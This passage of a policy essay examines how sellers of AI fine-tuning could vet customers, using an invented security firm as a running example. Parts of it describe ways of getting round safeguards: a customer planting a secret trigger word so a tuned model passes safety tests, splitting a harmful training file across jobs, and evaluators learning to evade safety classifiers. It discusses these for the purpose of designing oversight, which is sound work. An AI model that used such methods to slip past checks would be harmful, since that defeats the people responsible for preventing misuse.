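The big developers might also abuse a list. A start-up that fine-tunes a developer's models may compete with that developer, which would then have a commercial reason to label it a distiller. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objecting to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He was criticising a proposal to coordinate the pace of AI development, but his objection would apply equally to a list that only those companies controlled. Requiring evidence for each entry and letting the operator reject poorly supported ones would make abuse harder.

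### Personal data and reputation

The name and passport details of Kestrel Lane's director are personal data, unlike the company's registration number, so sellers would need a legal basis under UK and EU law to share them. Cifas relies on "legitimate interests", which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if its need outweighs the effect on the person. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that the database lets members spot fraud in real time with little inconvenience to applicants, and cites the rules members must follow.

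AI sellers could make a similar argument for a list of serious misuse. The argument would be much weaker for a list of every refusal, because more than two-thirds of the entries would be honest customers in the example of 10,000 applicants. Hashing the director's details wouldn't remove the problem, because the purpose would still be to recognise her. European law also places extra limits on records of criminal offences, which could affect an entry accusing her of fraud.

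Cifas requires members to tell people how their data may be used before searching for them in its database or adding them to it. An AI seller could put a similar notice on its application form. Adding customers it had refused before the notice existed to a shared list would be harder to justify.

Kestrel Lane could also sue for defamation if OpenAI wrongly told Microsoft that the firm was building cyberweapons. Truth is a defence. English law and many US states also protect some honest statements between parties who share an interest in the subject, but that protection can fail if the speaker acts maliciously or tells people who have no need to know.

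The wording of an entry therefore matters. OpenAI can prove an entry such as "Registration number did not match the official record on 3 June", and Kestrel Lane can correct it. "Suspected criminal" is much harder to defend and gives Microsoft less indication of what to check.

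## Common vetting standards

Sellers could close some of the gaps between their checks without telling each other whom they have refused. Each could apply the same minimum checks and make its own decision. Alternatively, the model's developer could vet each customer once for every cloud that sells the model, or an independent body could approve customers for all sellers. Researchers have proposed versions of each design, but mostly for rented computing power or ordinary access to models, so all of them would need changes to cover fine-tuning.

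Suppose OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all offered to fine-tune the same closed model, and Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm, wanted the model trained on its 400 old reports.

### The same minimum at every seller

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who train the largest AI models. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would check these details against official registries, ask broadly what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule included a similar ownership check but no question about purpose.

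Egan and Heim wanted these checks only for customers using about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers bill for each hour a chip runs, so they could measure this without looking at a customer's data. Kestrel Lane's job would fall far below the threshold. A rule for fine-tuning would need a different trigger, such as any job on a closed model above a certain level of capability.

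Changing the trigger weakens Egan and Heim's argument about cost. They expected the burden to be low because only a handful of models would qualify, and anyone who could pay for such training could afford the paperwork. There are far more fine-tuning customers, and some have only twelve employees. But fine-tuning makes it easier to verify a customer's stated purpose. Egan and Heim acknowledge that this is difficult for a provider that rents out chips, because it usually can't see what the customer does with them. A seller of hosted fine-tuning receives the training file and can compare it with the stated purpose.

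Under a common minimum standard, Kestrel Lane would have to tell OpenAI who was behind the foreign fund that owns a third of the firm. If OpenAI refused the firm because of the fund, Microsoft would have to ask the same question but could accept the risk. If an employee later used the tuned model to attack a hospital, Microsoft could suspend the firm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents this power to revoke access as a benefit of verifying customers. However, because each provider would still make its own decisions, the suspension would apply only at Microsoft. The firm could go to AWS the next day, and AWS would start vetting it from the beginning.

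A common minimum would help most where one seller was much laxer than another, but it would change nothing if it were no higher than the laxer seller's existing checks. Suppose 100 malicious applicants try two sellers that decide independently, with hypothetical refusal rates of 90% and 30%. Both sellers would refuse the same 27 applicants, and the other 73 would get fine-tuning from at least one seller. If the minimum raised the laxer seller's rate to 80%, both would refuse 72 and only 28 would get through.

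Somebody would also have to enforce the rules. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting, but also to more evasion by customers, some of whom split large transactions into small ones. A fine-tuning customer could similarly split a harmful training file into several harmless-looking jobs. The customer would have to run them all with one seller, because each seller keeps the weights of the models it trains, so a seller that tested the model after every job might still detect the harmful result.

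### One decision by the developer

Shah and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2025 account of access restrictions, describe how a developer could review customers itself. The developer would first decide which uses of a dangerous capability to allow. The customer would then submit a statement of intended use, much as researchers at many universities submit risky experiments to a review board. The developer could check a government ID, search terrorist lists and news reports for the applicant, and review the applicant's past requests to the model. Shah and colleagues also suggest learning from banks, which sometimes ask higher-risk customers for a full list of owners.

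Most of this concerns access to a finished model. For fine-tuning, they suggest the customer might give its dataset to a team at the developer that would train and test the model before the customer could use it. This resembles AWS's early specialist-run programme for Claude more than today's self-serve tools.

Shah and colleagues warn that attacks through training data can take many more forms than attacks through prompts, which would make the team's job hard. The team could add examples of safe behaviour to a suspicious file instead of rejecting it. It could also use Safe LoRA, a method that limits how training changes the model's weights to preserve its safety training. Shah and colleagues describe the early results as promising.

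Anthropic's linked accounts allow one decision to take effect on several clouds, but only for ordinary access. Fine-tuning also requires someone to check the training data. If OpenAI approved Kestrel Lane and the firm wanted to train on AWS, AWS could send OpenAI the 400 reports, which describe weaknesses in clients' networks, but that would break its promise not to share training data with third parties. AWS could instead run OpenAI's tests itself and send back only the results. This would protect the clients better, but OpenAI would have to trust AWS to run the tests properly.

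After the attack on the hospital, AWS would probably be the first to see the evidence. Once AWS reported it, OpenAI could withdraw its approval on all three platforms. But if AWS took a month to report it, the firm could keep using any models it had tuned elsewhere during that month. Cloud providers might also not want to tell OpenAI who their customers are, because OpenAI competes for the same business.

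If the developer refused 90% of the 100 malicious applicants, only ten would get fine-tuning. But as with a binding shared list, no other seller could accept a customer who had been wrongly refused.

### Approval by an independent body

In 2025, researchers developed the idea of "differential access" to AI's cyber capabilities, in which a developer gives people who defend computer systems better access than it gives potential attackers. The developer can let an outside body decide who qualifies, such as one that accredits security experts. That body might know the field better than the developer does, and it would have less reason to turn away the developer's competitors.

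Kestrel Lane would apply to this body once. The body would confirm the firm's legal status, assess its security practices and run background checks on named staff. Its approval might last a year, or only until the firm finished a particular project. The staff would then sign in to each seller's service with physical security keys, so a stolen password alone wouldn't let anyone use the firm's access.

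This process suits security specialists, but most fine-tuning customers probably aren't. A retailer that wants a model to sort complaints shouldn't need accreditation in cybersecurity. For fine-tuning, the body could offer a basic approval that covers identity and ownership, and review expertise only for sensitive purposes. Every seller would honour this approval, but each would still have to screen the training file and test the tuned model, because those results apply only to that file and model.

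If Kestrel Lane's employee attacked the hospital, the seller would report it to the body, which would suspend the firm's approval everywhere. The body could do this by keeping a register of current approvals, without a list of refusals. A firm missing from the register might have failed a check or never applied.

If sellers relied on one independent body to vet customers, a mistaken approval would give a customer access at every seller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters' own staff or accredited auditors check buyers, and that the exporter then confirm the results on a standard form. It warns that automated screening can miss owners who hide behind complex corporate structures if the data is incomplete. The independent body would have the same weakness if it relied on the same databases.

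The body could also test the tuned models, but testing would give it sensitive information. Outside evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers learn how to get around its safeguards, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A leak from the body could help attackers target every seller, so there is a good case for leaving the tests to whichever company runs the training.

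Auditors could check whether developers and cloud resellers vet customers properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of companies that develop frontier models, but it doesn't discuss audits of companies that only deploy models built by others. An audit regime for fine-tuning would have to include cloud resellers.

| Design | Who pays | Who sees confidential data | Main way it could fail |
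|---|---|---|---|
| Same minimum at every seller | Each seller for its own checks | Every seller the customer applies to | One seller judges the evidence too leniently |
| One decision by the developer | The developer for the review, the clouds for enforcement | The developer sees identity records; the cloud sees the training data and might have to share it | The developer decides wrongly, or a cloud doesn't report misuse |
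| Approval by an independent body | Applicants, sellers or a government | The body sees identity and staff records; the chosen seller sees the training data | The body approves the wrong customer for every seller |

### What an account tells the seller

Each of these designs requires sellers to recognise their customers, which sellers can already do to some extent. In September 2026, Ansari compared the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, using copies of their documentation dated 22 May. The comparison concerned ordinary access rather than fine-tuning, and covered AWS in less detail than the other three. One feature Ansari examined was "authenticated account identity and request tracing", which lets a seller link a request to the account that sent it and look up the request later.

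Ansari found this feature at all four companies and rated it "currently deployable", the highest of four ratings. For example, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic collected identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. The rating means only that the basic technology is in commercial use at a major provider. Ansari says the feature is "not full regulatory KYC".

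Ansari also assessed the feature against different adversaries, from ordinary users to hostile companies running the model, each at three levels of ability. Of the 12 combinations, it was adequate in two, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two and irrelevant in six. The study's ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgements. As a small check, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly with Ansari on five.

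Ansari left out Azure on the grounds that it was essentially OpenAI's service with Microsoft's business controls added. That is reasonable for comparing technology, but it makes the study less useful for comparing vetting, because OpenAI and Microsoft vet customers differently.

An authenticated account shows that a request came with valid credentials, but not who owns the customer, what the customer intends to do, or which person sent the request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway at a financial-services company through which employees use several developers' models. Employees sign in to the gateway with internal credentials, and the gateway supplies the developer's credential and records who made each request. The developer might therefore see only the company's account.

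If Kestrel Lane used such a gateway, Microsoft might need the firm's records to find out who attacked the hospital. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that sellers of the most capable models be able to trace all access to an accountable party. A seller could hold the firm accountable without knowing the employee's name, but it should then require the firm to keep records that identify its users.

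### An illustrative standard for a fine-tuning job

As an illustration, sellers might agree on the following minimum for fine-tuning a highly capable closed model. The limits and deadlines are invented.

| Check | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | Match the firm to an official register; check the government ID of one director and the account's administrator |
| Ownership | Identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the firm or controls it in another way, including through holding companies; check sanctions lists; repeat every year and after a change of owner |
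| Purpose | Record what the tuned model will do and who will be able to use it |
| Training data | Scan the examples and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, inspect the grader; have a person review any flagged file before refusing it |
| Tuned model | Send 500 harmful requests to both the original and the tuned model; block the tuned model if the share it carries out is more than three percentage points higher |
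| Monitoring | Keep logs for 30 days; investigate use that doesn't fit the stated purpose; require the customer to record which person sent each request; allow copies only to approved accounts |
| Appeal | Name the failed check within five working days; have a different reviewer decide any appeal within 20 |

Kestrel Lane would have to disclose the foreign fund, because its one-third stake exceeds the 25% threshold. The seller would still have to decide whether the fund was a reason to refuse. The data scan would probably flag the extortionists' threats, but a reviewer could see that the reports only quoted them and that quoting them fitted the firm's stated purpose.

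The tuned model might then fail its test. Suppose the original model carried out ten of the 500 harmful requests, or 2%, and the tuned model carried out 40, or 8%. That rise of six percentage points is double the three-point limit. If training had made no difference, chance would very rarely produce a gap of even three points. The seller could tell Kestrel Lane that most of the extra failures were on requests to write attack code. The firm only wants the model to learn the format of its reports, so it could remove the code from the training file and try again.

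A dishonest customer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret code word, and the 500 requests would almost certainly not include that word. The standard therefore requires monitoring even after a model passes. If the seller noticed the attack on the hospital, it could suspend the model, preserve the logs and ask Kestrel Lane which employee had sent the requests, but it couldn't undo harm the attack had already caused.

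### Objections to a common standard

Small firms might find these checks expensive. A three-hour application review at $80 an hour would cost $240, which could be more than the price of a small training job. Small sellers would have difficulty too. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calls customer checks "particularly promising" for AI tools used in biology, but argues that developers would need financial and technical support to control access at scale. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that licensing AI companies may favour established ones over competitors.

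Egan and Heim suggested light checks for cloud customers in general and full due diligence only above their threshold. Fine-tuning sellers could similarly run only an automated search of the company register for customers tuning small, weak models, and apply the full standard to the most capable models. This would spare most small customers but not Kestrel Lane, whose files would often need a human reviewer. The seller could spread the cost of reviews across all its customers so that flagged firms don't pay more.

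Privacy is another concern. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider it incompatible with privacy rules for cloud providers to identify their customers, and they doubt whether providers could legally monitor customers' content on a large scale. Hosted fine-tuning is an easier case because the seller has to process the training file anyway. The seller could also delete a customer's passport image after verifying it. Human review is harder to justify if the file contains patient records or, as in Kestrel Lane's case, details of weaknesses in clients' networks. The customer could remove names before uploading the file, and the seller could show its reviewer only the flagged passages.

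If sellers wrote the standard, they might agree only to what the laxest of them already did. They would also have a commercial reason to monitor less than their rivals, since many customers want privacy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to screen "users with high output needs". But a customer can do a lot of damage with a small training file and a modest number of requests, so the company might never check a dangerous customer's identity. The same company also promises to restrict unsafeguarded fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, Nvidia's fine-tuning tool.

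A regulator could make weak standards harder to hide by testing sellers. It might send each one the same 20 applications, some with forged company records or harmful training files, and publish how many each seller accepted. This would measure sellers' conduct rather than their promises. Testing would work best if the regulator could also fine sellers that kept failing, as US regulators eventually did with banks.

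Checks on closed models also don't stop a refused customer from downloading an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues report that some small open models can match larger ones if they use more computation per question. In one case, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Vetting is therefore most useful for closed models that are well ahead of the open ones, and sellers could relax the more expensive checks as open models caught up. A refused customer would need hardware and some expertise to train an open model, which might stop an inexperienced fraudster but would be a minor inconvenience for a security firm. If the standard were too burdensome, Kestrel Lane might choose an open model even though a seller would have approved the firm. It could then train on all 400 reports, including the attack code, and no seller would test the model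 or monitor how employees used it.
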